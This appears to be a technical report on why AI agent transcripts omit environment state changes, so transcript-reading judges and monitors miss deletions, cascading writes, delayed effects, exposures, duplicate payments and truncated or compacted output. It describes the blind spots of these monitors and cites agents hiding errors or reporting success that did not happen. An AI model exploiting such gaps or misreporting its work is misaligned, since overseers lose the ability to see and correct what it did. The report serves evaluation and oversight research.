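# Environment state changes that AI agent transcripts and action logs do not record

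## How an agent acts, and what its transcript contains

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, query a database, send mail or make a payment. Some calls only fetch information. Calls that create, alter or remove something outside the conversation are writes, and their effects remain after the run ends. The environment state is everything that an agent's calls can alter, such as files, database rows, sent mail, account balances and access permissions.

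Developers mostly rely on a judge, either a person or another language model, to assess how well an agent did and whether it did any harm. The judge usually reads the transcript, the text record of the run, which researchers also call a trajectory or a trace. A transcript contains the instruction, the agent's tool calls, the text that the tools returned, the agent's final message and sometimes its reasoning. It does not record the state of the environment, so when a tool changes a great deal but returns one line of text, or none, the judge scores the run without knowing what changed.

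### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is an engineer's account of the loop behind Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine. The program that runs this loop, called the harness, puts the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user or asks for a tool call. It cannot run anything itself, so the request is structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the tool is a shell and the command is `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file.

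The harness runs the command and appends both the command and any text it returns to the prompt. It then sends the longer prompt to the model, which can use the result and make another call. A turn can include hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model writes a message instead of a call.

That growing prompt is roughly the transcript. Codex stores it as a list of typed items: a reasoning item (a readable summary plus an encrypted block), a call with its arguments, and the output of the call. The output item holds only text, which is all that a call like `cat README.md` is meant to produce but only a by-product of a command that writes. Bolin notes that because tool calls can modify the local environment, the agent's output "is not limited to the assistant message", and that the main product is often the code on the user's disk. Every turn still ends with a message, such as "I added the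 architecture.md you asked for", but no step in the loop Bolin describes checks that claim against the disk.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, defines the transcript as the complete record of an attempt at a task, and the outcome as the final state of the environment. For Anthropic's API, the complete record is the full list of messages at the end of the run, so a transcript can be complete and still omit most of the outcome.

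### Notation

Let *s* be the environment state just before a call, and let *a* be the action, which is the call with its arguments. The state after the call is T(*s*, *a*). The harness adds *o* = O(*s*, *a*) to the transcript, where *o* consists of the call and the text that came back.

The tools in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline, work almost exactly like this. Each tool is a Python function that takes the current database and the agent's call and returns a new database and an observation. The agent sees only the observation, and can read and alter the database only through the tools. These functions are deterministic, but real systems often are not. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a "turn off lights" command that works 90% of the time and otherwise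 changes nothing because of network delay or a system error. For such a command, T(*s*, *a*) is a probability distribution over next states. The simpler version, with one next state, is enough for what follows.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), a paper on guard models (models that check the behaviour of other models), writes the trajectory of a run as ((*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)), with one pair for each step. Each *a* is a call and each *o* is only the text it returned, so the trajectory does not include the states between steps. For brevity, *a* can also stand for all the calls in a run and *o* for the whole transcript.

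The trouble is that O can map many different states to the same text. Take two starting states *s*₁ and *s*₂ with

O(*s*₁, *a*) = O(*s*₂, *a*),

and suppose that the change from *s*₁ to T(*s*₁, *a*) did damage while the change from *s*₂ to T(*s*₂, *a*) did none. Let J be any judge that reads only the transcript. Both runs have the same *o*, so J(*o*) is the same for both (for a judge with some randomness, the odds of each verdict are the same). J must either pass the damaging run or fail the harmless one. A cleverer judge does no better, because the information is missing from its input.

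Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this situation with human evaluators in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, and point out that observations can be ambiguous even when they involve no randomness. In their example, an agent installs software and sends the error messages to `/dev/null`, which discards them. A person who reads the log and sees no errors can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never touched the system. They let O depend on the state alone, whereas in this report it also depends on the call, because the way an agent calls a tool affects what the tool prints. Their main result is a proof that training on feedback from such evaluators can favour agents that look better than they are, and it depends on the same many-to-one mapping.

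### A constructed example

This example is invented, but the command is real. An administrator asks an agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent makes a single call.

| Item | Content | In the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `rm -rf /srv/app/tmp` | Yes |
| Tool return | (empty) | Yes |
| Closing message | "I removed the temporary folder /srv/app/tmp, so the disk has free space again." | Yes |
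| Files before | `/srv/app/config.yaml`<br>`/srv/app/tmp/build-1.tar` (6 GB)<br>`/srv/app/tmp/build-2.tar` (5 GB)<br>`/srv/app/tmp/invoices.csv` (2 MB, the only copy) | No |
| Files after | `/srv/app/config.yaml` | No |

The empty return is normal for `rm`, the standard Unix command for deleting files. Its official specification, The Open Group's *rm*, includes a nearly identical example, `rm -Rf junk`, which removes the folder `junk` and all its contents without prompting.

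The removal of the folder `/srv/app/tmp` is a **stated** change, because the agent names the folder in its call and says in its closing message that the folder is gone.

The loss of the folder's contents is **implied**. The transcript does not record it, but a reader who knows that `-r` deletes a folder and everything in it can infer it. Readers who know more can infer more. For example, a colleague who knows that the nightly build leaves its archives in this folder can infer that the archives were deleted too.

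The loss of `invoices.csv` is **absent** from the transcript. Somebody had put the file in the wrong place, no text in the run mentions it, and general knowledge of Unix or servers isn't enough to infer it. The loss is also a side effect, a change that the task did not ask for, because deleting 2 MB of invoices did nothing to fix the full disk. A judge who marks the run down on the suspicion that a folder called `tmp` held something valuable will also mark down harmless runs in which the folder held only build archives, since the same suspicion applies to them.

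These labels depend on both the change and the transcript. If the agent had listed the folder before deleting it, the transcript would contain the name `invoices.csv`, and the file's loss would be at least implied. The current edition of the specification, from The Open Group (2024), also lists a `-v` option, which in common versions of `rm` prints each name as the command removes it. If the agent had used that option, the loss would be stated.

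At least three starting states fit the transcript in this example: the folder with the invoices in it, the folder with only the build archives, and no folder at all. The last fits because `rm` with the `-f` option writes no error message for files that do not exist and does not change its exit status (the number a program returns to indicate success or failure), according to the manual page that Arch Linux publishes. The agent receives the same empty output in each case, so it has no reason to close with a different message.

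All three runs also end in the same state, with only `config.yaml` on the disk. Inspecting the server afterwards therefore reveals no more about the invoices than reading the transcript does. Only the file list from before the run can show what happened to them. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) encountered this problem in one of the tests in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. An agent had deleted documents, and a judge with read access to the environment but no transcript could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

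A transcript can miss a change even when the command that caused it produces output. Setia and colleagues give an invented example in which a user asks an agent to send a slide deck to an internal mail group. The agent sends the right deck to the right group, and the transcript looks routine. But the group's member list, which is not in the transcript, includes an address outside the company, so the deck is sent there too.

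### Unread changes and false reports

A judge can also miss a change that the transcript does contain. If the agent had listed the folder first and `invoices.csv` was on line 900 of the listing, a judge that skims would miss it. Evaluators may also show the judge only part of the transcript. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a trajectory as a goal, a series of steps (each a thought, a tool call and an observation) and a final reply. The judge receives a chosen view of the trajectory, and one common view contains only the goal and the final reply. The paper's test environment has a refund tool that, like a real payment system, will pay out on an order whose eligibility the agent never checked. A judge that sees only the goal and the final reply cannot tell that the agent skipped the check, although the steps show it.

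If the transcript records a change but the judge misses it, the solution is to show the judge more of the transcript or use a more careful judge. Neither helps if the transcript doesn't record the change. These two problems are easy to confuse when a judge passes a bad run, but searching the full transcript for the change shows which one occurred.

A transcript can also report a change that never took place. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. In the disk example, this happens if the folder never existed. `rm` returns nothing, and the agent announces that it has removed a folder and freed some space. The agent need not be lying, because `rm` also returns nothing when it succeeds. A judge that trusts the text will credit the agent with work it did not do. False reports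 are often easier to catch than deletions missing from the transcript, because it is enough to check the environment after the run, for example by looking for the reservation in the database.

### Who reads transcripts, and why text

Developers use judges' assessments of transcripts to train the next version of an agent. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists reward signals for reinforcement learning among the main uses of language-model judges. In one training method, described in *What and When to Distill* (2026), a judge reads a finished run and writes a short diagnosis that must begin by stating whether the run succeeded. A teacher model then uses the diagnosis as guidance. A judge that sees only the run's text has no basis for mentioning the lost invoices, so the agent learns nothing from losing them.

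Benchmarks use transcript judges for scoring. A judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) has two inputs, the instruction and the trajectory, and the judge answers true or false to whether the agent completed the task. Monitors, which look for misbehaviour in an agent's work, mostly read the same material. Setia and colleagues observe that monitoring research keeps to the transcript, and that when researchers vary what the monitor sees, they vary how much of the agent's reasoning or message log it receives. Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts to check whether their automatic graders work, though the company's guide warns that manual review takes a lot of time and does not scale.

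The alternative is a state check, which inspects the environment itself. Many developers avoid state checks because they take a lot of work to build, as τ-bench shows. Yao and colleagues score a τ-bench run mainly by comparing the final database with a correct one. This is fair only if each task has exactly one correct final database, so they wrote each user's instructions by hand, ran an agent on them, removed ambiguities and ran it again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times. This produced 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and their checks are of no use for an agent that edits video or manages a calendar.

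*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the custom checks with grading notes, which are short sentences such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A language-model judge receives the task, one note and the trajectory, and returns 1 if the agent achieved the subgoal and 0 if not. The agent's progress is the share of notes that score 1. The judge needs no access to the environment, and the same procedure works for airline bookings, text messages and reminders with much less custom infrastructure.

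Judging from transcripts is also cheaper. A transcript judge can work with one model call per run. In one test by Setia and colleagues, an agentic judge, which inspects the environment with its own tools, made about 26 calls and cost about 51 cents per run. An agentic judge also needs the environment to still exist and someone to grant it access, whereas anyone can store a transcript and score it again later.

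Chong and colleagues guard against unreliable verdicts by running the judge several times on each note and taking the majority. This reduces the effect of the judge's randomness, but every vote is based on the same trajectory. If the agent calls a tool to switch on a device's Wi-Fi and the tool returns nothing, every vote relies on the recorded call and the agent's statement, without evidence from the device that the Wi-Fi is on.

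## Kinds of state change that a transcript can leave out

An empty tool return is the simplest reason a change is missing from the transcript. There are at least seven others, and for each the missing information is in a different place, such as a manual, a script, a database's settings, the previous day's backup, or someone else's computer. Several of these reasons can apply in one run. The table gives an invented example of each kind for files, messages, money and permissions.

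| Kind of change | Files | Messages | Money | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent success and overwriting | A copy replaces an existing report | A command-line mailer sends a letter and prints nothing | A script changes a shop's prices and prints nothing | A command opens a folder to all users and prints nothing |
| Work inside a named program | An installer edits the user's settings | A test suite mails real customers | A test suite charges a live card | A migration gives an account new rights |
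| Consequences the service adds | Deleting a project deletes its attachments | Closing a ticket notifies 40 followers | Cancelling an order starts a refund | Reassigning equipment lowers a clearance |
| Later effects | A cleanup job runs at midnight | A newsletter leaves the queue at 9:00 | A free trial turns into a monthly fee | A temporary role expires during a holiday |
| Latent exposure | A private folder gets a public link | A mailbox starts forwarding to an outside address | A card's spending limit goes up | A new access key has administrator rights |
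| Losses against the earlier state | A new version replaces the only copy | A template loses its legal notice | A wrong account number replaces the right one | A new member list replaces the old one |
| Repeated writes | A log gets the same entry twice | A client gets the same letter twice | A customer pays twice | Two keys exist and nobody tracks the first |
| Effects elsewhere | A partner's server copies the deletion | A recipient forwards the mail | A supplier ships the goods | A stranger downloads the data while the link is open |

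### Silent success and overwriting

Most Unix commands that change files print nothing when they succeed. If an agent runs `cp draft.md report.md`, the command replaces any existing `report.md`, and the output is empty whether or not there was one. A reader can infer the new contents from the call, which names both files, but the transcript doesn't record the loss of an old version unless the agent listed or read the file earlier. The old version survives only in a backup, a snapshot or a version history. The command `mv` and the shell's `>` operator can also overwrite a file without printing anything.

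Even when a command prints something, the output can omit the files it changed. Under The Open Group's specification of `rm`, if `b.log` does not exist, `rm a.log b.log c.log` writes an error message about it and goes on to the remaining files. The only output in the transcript is then about `b.log`, not the two files that the command deleted.

`rm` normally asks a person at a terminal for confirmation before it removes a write-protected file. Under an older edition of The Open Group's specification, it skips this prompt when its input does not come from a terminal, which is how many harnesses run commands. An agent may therefore delete a file that somebody protected in order to keep it, and the transcript will show neither the protection nor a request for confirmation.

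Some harnesses insert a message when a command prints nothing. According to Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, a documentation page for the coding agent SWE-agent, a command with empty output produces the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output." The only stated condition is empty output, so the message could also appear after a command that signals failure. For example, `test -d backup` checks whether a folder exists, but it prints nothing and signals a missing folder through its exit status. Under this rule, the agent would be told that the command ran successfully even if the folder were missing.

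An exit status of 0, the usual sign of success, does not prove that a command worked. A reply in *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's support forum, describes a fault in which the terminal tool fails but returns empty output, a running time of 0 milliseconds and exit status 0. The most common cause is a working folder that someone has moved, renamed or deleted. A judge would need to know about this fault and see the running time to suspect that a `cp` command with no output had copied nothing.

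### Work inside a script, installer or test suite

When an agent starts a program by name, the transcript contains the name and whatever the program prints, which may show only a small part of what the program does.

A database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, can delete data without the transcript showing it. In the web framework Django, for example, `python manage.py migrate` might return `Applying billing.0007_cleanup... OK` after removing a column that held a value for each of 80,000 customers. If the agent wrote or opened the migration file earlier in the run, the transcript contains the code, and a reader can infer the loss. Otherwise the transcript doesn't show the loss, because "cleanup" could mean almost anything. The migration file in the repository shows which column was removed, but the values survive only in a backup.

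Package installers can run scripts that come with the packages. When someone runs `npm install`, the standard command for installing JavaScript packages, versions 7 to 10 of npm run these scripts by default and hide their output unless one fails. The transcript might show only `added 212 packages in 9s`. A reader can infer that package files were added, but not whether a script also downloaded another program or edited a file in the user's home folder. Evidence of those changes is in the package's source code and on the disk.

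Even running a test suite can change the environment, because tests run the code they check. If that code sends invoices, a test may send some. Whether they reach anyone can depend on a configuration file that points to a dummy mail server on one machine and the real one on another. The command returns `48 passed in 6.21s` either way. Pytest, a widely used Python test program, also hides anything that passing tests print by default, so a line such as "sent invoice to customer 311" would appear only if that test failed. The mail provider's list of sent messages would show whether any invoices went out.

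### Consequences that the service adds

A call to a service can trigger further writes that the response does not report. For example, an agent sends the database system PostgreSQL the command `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4187;` and gets back `DELETE 1`. The number counts only the rows deleted from the customers table. If the orders table is linked to the customers table with the setting `ON DELETE CASCADE`, the command also deletes the customer's 36 orders, but the count is still 1. PostgreSQL would return the same result if the customer had no orders, or if the database were set to keep the orders and clear the customer's number from each. A judge who has seen the table definitions can infer that any linked orders were deleted, but not that there were 36 of them.

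Business software does this much more, because each company adds its own rules. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and user accounts. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules, which are small automatic reactions to changes in the data, and 55 longer workflows.

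Their main example involves two of these workflows. One lowers a user's clearance level by 1 when the user has more than three pieces of equipment. The other removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user has. An agent assigns two items to a user whose clearance is high enough for both. An assignment puts the user over the limit, the clearance drops, and the system then removes equipment that the user was entitled to a moment earlier. The agent sees only that its calls succeeded, and the transcript doesn't record the lower clearance or the removed equipment.

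One update operation in the same environment led to 88 recorded field changes across four tables, one for the incident (a report of an IT fault) and three for deadlines and measurements. Gupta and colleagues exclude the platform's internal system tables from this count, where a single action can cause hundreds more changes. The platform's audit log lists the changes, with the old and new value of each field, but they note that such logs are often unavailable in practice because they are expensive, slow systems down and may require special access rights.

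A service can also add a consequence just by looking something up, without writing anything unexpected. In the slide deck example from Setia and colleagues, the mail server looks up the group's members. The member list is easy to retrieve from the server, but nothing in the transcript prompts anyone to do so.

### Effects that come later

A transcript ends when the agent writes its last message, and some changes have not happened by then.

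The command `crontab new-jobs.txt` replaces a user's list of scheduled jobs and prints nothing. If the old list included a nightly backup that the new one lacks, the first visible consequence is a missing backup file the following night, perhaps ten hours after the run ended. A reader who knows `crontab` can infer from the transcript that the list was replaced. The transcript doesn't record the loss of the backup job, and somebody would have to compare the new list with a copy of the old one to find it. If the developer deletes the test environment after each run, it is gone before the backup is due, so nobody can notice that the backup is missing.

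Recurring charges are easier to anticipate. An agent that signs its user up for a 30-day free trial may get back a subscription with the status `trialing` and nothing due that day. The monthly fee starts on day 31. The transcript implies this fee because the call names the plan, and the provider's list of subscriptions shows it immediately. A judge who checked only the account balance during the trial would miss the fee, because the balance would be unchanged.

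When a mail server accepts a message, it has only agreed to try to deliver it. The message may then sit in a queue, reach the recipient an hour later or bounce. Similarly, a background process started with `&` at the end of a shell command can keep running and writing data long after the agent has reported finishing its task.

Delays and automatic reactions often occur together. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026), also based on ServiceNow, gives an example in which an agent sets an incident to the highest priority. The system then assigns the incident to someone, sends a notification, creates an escalation record and starts a timer for the deadline in the service agreement. The first three are database changes that a check straight after the run could find. The timer, however, has only started counting down, and whether the company misses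 its deadline depends on what people do over the next few hours.

Inspecting the environment alone can miss delayed effects. In one test by Setia and colleagues, which involved a keylogger (a program that records what a person types), the effect had not yet appeared when the judge with access to the environment looked for it. That judge missed the harm, as did one that read only the transcript, but a judge with both caught it. The call that sets up a delayed effect can be better evidence than the current state of the system.

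### Changes of permission or exposure

Some writes do no damage themselves but make later damage possible. On a Linux machine, `usermod -aG docker alice` adds the account `alice` to the group `docker` and prints nothing. Docker runs other software in isolated containers, and on a standard installation any member of the group can use it to take full control of the machine. The command shows the new membership, but a reader has to know Docker to infer that Alice also gained this control. Every service works as before, and the change does no harm until Alice, or someone who has stolen her password, uses that control.

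The details of an exposure can also be in a file that the transcript only names. On Amazon's cloud, `aws s3api put-bucket-policy --bucket reports --policy file://policy.json` sets the access rules for a storage bucket and returns nothing. If `policy.json` gives everyone read access, and the account's settings allow such a rule, anyone on the internet can then read the reports. A judge can read the rule in the transcript if the agent wrote `policy.json` during the run, but if the file already existed, the transcript doesn't show the exposure and the judge has to check the current policy to find it.

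Sometimes a transcript records the permission an agent grants in full but leaves out the facts that make it a violation. One rule in the test by Gupta and colleagues is that a user must not have the same role as their manager. An agent gives a user a role, the tool confirms it, and both the call and the return are accurate. To see the violation, a judge would have to look up the user's manager and then the manager's roles, which means reading three tables.

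Permission changes that widen access are hard to score even when the judge knows about them, because no harm has occurred by the time of the verdict and none may ever occur. Access logs can show whether anyone used the new access, but only later, and only if logging was on. A judge could instead score the exposure itself by comparing the old and new permissions to see who can now do something they could not do before.

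### Losses visible only against the earlier state

The invoices in the disk example left no trace when they disappeared, because a folder without invoices looks the same whether or not it once had some. Replaced values are even harder to notice because nothing is missing.

Suppose an agent runs `UPDATE suppliers SET iban = '...' WHERE id = 12;`, with a full bank account number in place of the dots, and PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 1`. The old and new numbers both look valid, and the agent may have corrected a typing error or replaced the right number with a wrong one. The old number would show which happened, but it isn't in the call or the return, and the update removed it from the table. Unless the agent read the row first, the old number is missing from the transcript and has to be recovered from a backup, or from a history table if the company keeps one. Setia and colleagues constructed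 a similar case, in which an agent stored a decoy payment card in place of the user's own and the transcript recorded an ordinary write.

When an agent reads a file before overwriting it, the transcript records only the old lines that the agent viewed. Princeton NLP found that its file viewer works best when it displays just 100 lines per turn. If an agent opens a 600-line configuration file, views one such screen and then writes a new file in its place, 500 of the old lines never appear in the transcript. A judge may think the agent checked the whole file before replacing it, although the agent saw only a sixth of it.

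Tool designers can reduce this problem by making a tool's output identify what it replaced. When an agent uses `git push --force` to replace the history of a shared code project, the output includes a line such as `+ 3f2a1b9...8c4d7e0 main -> main (forced update)`. The first code identifies the version that the push replaced. The transcript still doesn't show whose work was in that version, but a judge can see that it was replaced, and an administrator can often use the code to restore it. Neither `cp` nor `UPDATE` returns anything comparable by default.

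### Repeated writes after an unclear return

An agent calls a payment tool to send €400 and gets back "Tool execution timed out". It calls the tool again, and this time the payment goes through. The transcript contains two calls and one confirmation, but the recipient may have received €400 or €800. A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time, so the service may have made the first payment and been slow to report it. A reader can infer from the transcript that a duplicate payment is possible, but has to check the service's list of payments to find out whether one was made.

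After a timeout, an internal server error or a garbled reply, it is unclear whether the service did the work, since it may have finished before the error occurred. A refusal because the agent lacks authorisation or has sent too many requests normally means that the service did nothing.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents cope with the faults of real tools, and its six error types include all of these. The harness intercepts an agent's first tool call and returns an error instead of the result. An agent that tries the correct tool again gets full marks, and one that gives up or repeats a wrong call gets zero. This scoring is sensible for a weather lookup, but for a payment it rewards a retry that can charge a customer twice. Because the score depends on which tool the agent chooses in the next turn, an agent that first checked whether the money had gone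 out would apparently get no credit. Zhou and colleagues set out to measure persistence, so their scores are not evidence that an agent retries safely.

Payment services such as Stripe let a program attach an idempotency key to a request, an identifier that stays the same when the program sends the request again. The service recognises the key and returns the first result instead of making a second payment. If the key is among the arguments in the transcript, a judge can check that both calls used the same one. Often, though, the software between the agent and the service adds the key or retries a failed request on its own. The transcript shows neither, so one recorded call can represent three attempts.

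A failed lookup can cause a different kind of duplicate. In a case from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of agents that divide up office work, a model had to update an existing incident, INC_051. It passed that ID to a lookup tool that expected a number in another format, concluded from the failure that the incident did not exist, and created a similar one. Several later steps were correct but were attached to the wrong record. The judge noticed, partly because the task named INC_051. If the task had said "update the open incident about the printer", the judge might well have mistaken the new record for the old one.

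### Effects on machines and people elsewhere

An agent's actions can affect people in ways that neither the transcript nor a copy of the agent's environment records. Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong delivery date, and the customer cancels a day's work to wait at home. The transcript contains the full text of the email and the mail tool's result, `{"status": "sent"}`, but not the customer's cancellation.

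Automated systems pass on effects in much the same way. Many online shops notify a warehouse automatically when an order changes to "paid". If an agent sets that status by mistake, the tool returns the updated order and the warehouse packs the goods. Changing the status back does not undo the packing. The evidence is in the warehouse's system or with the courier, and the developer may have no right to look at either. A deletion that spreads to a partner's copy of the data raises the same difficulty, and that copy might have been the only usable backup.

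A knowledgeable judge can infer that an email will probably be read or that a paid order will probably ship, but neither the transcript nor the environment shows what the recipient did. Developers who test agents usually replace mail servers and payment systems with stand-ins. This protects the public, but it also means that nobody reads the email and no order ships during the test, so the judge has to imagine these consequences.

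### How much a knowledgeable judge could infer

One objection to this list is that transcripts may imply most of the missing changes. Language models are trained on manuals, so a model judging a transcript can apply the facts that `cp` overwrites files and that a free trial turns into a subscription, even when the transcript doesn't state them.

The objection is partly valid for shell commands. As Setia and colleagues point out, a bash command, unlike a click, describes its own effect. For example, `chmod 777 uploads` names the operation, the folder and the new permissions. A record of a click at a certain point on a web page contains none of this unless it also describes the button.

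Nair and colleagues measured how well language models predict state changes in a business system. They gave the models an action, the relevant records and the table layout, and asked which fields would change. They then carried out the action on a live ServiceNow system and compared the predictions with its audit log. The score is the number of changes that were both predicted and real, divided by the number that were predicted, real or both, so a perfect prediction scores 1. A model that predicts 4 changes when 10 occur, and gets 3 right, scores 3/11, or 0.27.

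| Type of effect | Without the company's rules | With the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects on the table that the action names | 0.56–0.60 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Effects that rules cause in other tables | 0–0.04 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Fields that two or more rules set to different values | 0 | 0.55–0.60 |

Of the seven models the ranges cover, six scored exactly 0 on rule-driven effects in other tables when they did not have the rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.04. Large and small models scored nearly the same here, which suggests that a stronger judge would not help much. Giving the models the rules helped, as did letting four of them look up the rules in the live system, where they scored 0.62–0.65 on the same effects.

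This test covers only 37 actions. It may be harder than a judge's job in one respect, because the tables were invented and the models could not draw on what they knew of ServiceNow. On real ServiceNow tables, also without the rules, the four best-known commercial models scored between 0.32 and 0.45 for picking out the right fields. The models in the test also did not see what the tool returned, as a judge does, but they had the relevant records as they stood before the action, which a judge often lacks.

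Even with complete rules, models missed about a third of the possible score. Nair and colleagues examined two cases by hand and found that models predicted only 1 to 3 fields of a newly created record when 7 to 12 had changed. In long chains of rules, models also found 75–85% of the changes from the first couple of rules but only 4–11% of those from rules that ran late in the sequence.

Gupta and colleagues ran a test that is closer to judging. They showed four capable models finished runs in which an agent's actions had broken a constraint, and asked them to identify the constraint and the action that broke it. The models were right in 4–6% of cases when they had only the tool returns, and in 24–42% when they also had the audit log. Experts had designed all 50 runs so that hidden workflows would cause the violation, so these figures don't measure how often such violations occur in ordinary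 use. Still, the models could rarely work out a hidden consequence from the calls and returns, and the log helped without making the task easy. The logs were long, and the models did worst on runs in which several constraints interacted.

Some tools have no manual. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools whose documentation is missing or wrong from tools that even their makers cannot fully describe, such as a search engine with a neural ranking system. Its remedy is to let agents use the tools, study the results and write better documentation. That works for behaviour that shows up in a tool's output or affects whether the task succeeds. It would teach a judge little about a write that is missing from the tool's output, because the runs used to produce the documentation would omit it too.

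What a judge can infer therefore depends on whether it lacks a rule about how the system responds to a call (part of T, in the previous section's notation) or a fact about the system's state just before the call (part of *s*).

Public knowledge of T is enough for a judge to infer the intended effect of most silent commands, the access that a standard permission change grants, and delayed effects whose schedule or price is in the call. Scripts, installers, migrations and a company's own business rules are also part of T, but the judge has to be given them. A developer can supply them once and reuse them for every run, as long as nobody changes the rules.

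A judge who knows a system's rules still can't infer facts that vary from run to run, such as the old bank account number, the 36 orders, the members of the mailing group and the outcome of the payment that timed out. Knowing all of PostgreSQL's source code, for example, would not tell the judge what the supplier's account number was yesterday. Even the developer may not know the effects on people and systems elsewhere. A knowledgeable judge could therefore infer most changes that follow from what a call generally does, but not losses, duplicates and outside effects, where the harm depends on the particular data and systems the call affected.

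## How logging choices decide what a judge reads

A fact that a judge needs is often recorded somewhere, such as in a script's output or a cloud provider's log, but never reaches the judge's prompt. It can be left out of the text a tool returns, the log the harness keeps, the records the harness exports to a monitoring system, the logs that other systems keep, or the prompt a developer writes for the judge. At each of these stages, someone chooses what to keep, usually to save money or protect privacy rather than to help a judge.

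An invented run lets us follow one event through all five. An architect asks an agent to clear out the old drafts of a building project and let the client see the final plans. The agent finds `tidy.py`, a script a colleague left in the project folder, and runs it without opening it. The script deletes 40 files from the `drafts` folder on the architect's computer, including `survey-signed.pdf`, the only copy of a signed land survey. It then changes the access rules of a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud so that anyone on the internet can read the `plans` folder.

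### The tool's return

The colleague who wrote `tidy.py` decided what it prints. One line per deleted file would have put the survey's name in the transcript, but the script prints only "Tidy complete.", which is enough for someone who knows what it does. People who write tools for agents have another reason to be brief, because a long return stays in the prompt and adds to the cost of every later step.

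A tool can also report facts that the agent did not ask for. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Tools reference* states that the editing tool in the coding agent Claude Code can sometimes still edit a file that somebody has changed since the agent last read it. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes, so a judge can see that someone else was working on the file.

According to the same documentation, a user on Linux can cap the memory that the agent's commands may use. If the commands can't stay under the cap, the operating system kills one of them, and that command's result doesn't mention the cap. If this had happened to `tidy.py` after 25 deletions, the transcript would contain a failed command but not the names of the 25 deleted files.

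### The harness log

Suppose `tidy.py` instead prints a line for every file it examines, and thousands of lines come before the one about the survey. Most harnesses shorten an output of that length before the model sees it.

As of September 2026, Claude Code gives the model the full output of a successful command up to roughly 30,000 characters. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview from the start and the path of a file containing the output. The agent can open that file, but a judge who receives only the transcript can't. For a failed command, the limit is roughly 10,000 characters, and the model gets only the beginning and end of a longer output, with no path to a saved copy. The missing text can matter to a judge, because a command may make some of its changes before it fails. If `tidy.py` deletes the files and then crashes while changing the bucket's rules, the line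 about the survey may be in the part that was cut.

Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists a setting for how much output Claude Code reads back into a command's result, with a default of 30,000 characters and a maximum of 150,000. But according to the *Tools reference*, raising this limit does not change how much of a successful command's output the model receives directly. A separate setting, `bashOutputMaxChars`, controls that amount and goes up to 128,000 characters.

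OpenAI's Codex measures the limit in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its *Configuration Reference*, as of June 2026, describes a token budget for storing each tool output in the history. Its *Sample Configuration* shows a budget of 12,000 tokens as an example, not a stated default.

Size limits can also combine to lose output. In *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a bug report on the Cursor forum, a user describes a June 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent that cuts shell output at 20,000 characters but saves a full copy only if the output reaches 40,000. A 30,000-character output would then permanently lose its last third. The report relies on how the user's agents described their own tools, so it is weak evidence of a fault.

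Long runs also lose information through compaction, which OpenAI defines as "Summarizing older context so long-running work can continue." Codex does this automatically when the history passes a certain number of tokens. A listing that included `survey-signed.pdf` might become "cleaned up the drafts folder". This affects the judge if the developer gives it the shortened history instead of the original messages. A model writes the summary to help the agent continue, so it may not mention every file the agent touched. Codex lets users replace the instructions for the summary, so a developer could ask for a list of every write.

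Subagents can leave an even larger gap in the transcript. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, which works in a separate context and returns a single text result. The parent agent does not see the subagent's tool calls or their outputs. If the architect's agent had delegated the tidying, its transcript might contain only "The drafts are gone and the client can see the plans." It would not contain the command `python tidy.py`, so a judge could not tell that a script was involved. The developer would also have to supply the subagent's log.

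The harness may also leave out the agent's reasoning. Codex has a setting that hides reasoning from its terminal display and from the output of its non-interactive mode, and another that turns off reasoning summaries. Reasoning is poor evidence of what happened to the files, because the agent can be wrong about that, but it can show what the agent knew. Running the script after noticing the signed survey is a different mistake from never looking, but without the reasoning the two runs can have the same transcript.

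A complete log may also be gone by the time someone wants to read it. In September 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Code by default keeps transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days after the last activity. Codex users can turn off transcript saving, or cap the size of the history file, in which case Codex drops the oldest entries.

### The exported trace

A company that runs many agents usually collects their records in a central monitoring system. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending such records, represents a run as a trace, which is a tree of timed steps called spans. Its rules for generative AI specify which details each record should contain.

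OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lists the numbers of input and output tokens as "Recommended" but the messages as "Opt-In", meaning that software should record messages only if the user asks for it. The messages include the tool calls. In the conventions' example, a record without messages would lack the call to a weather tool, its argument (Paris) and its result (rainy, 57°F). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", so these rules may still change.

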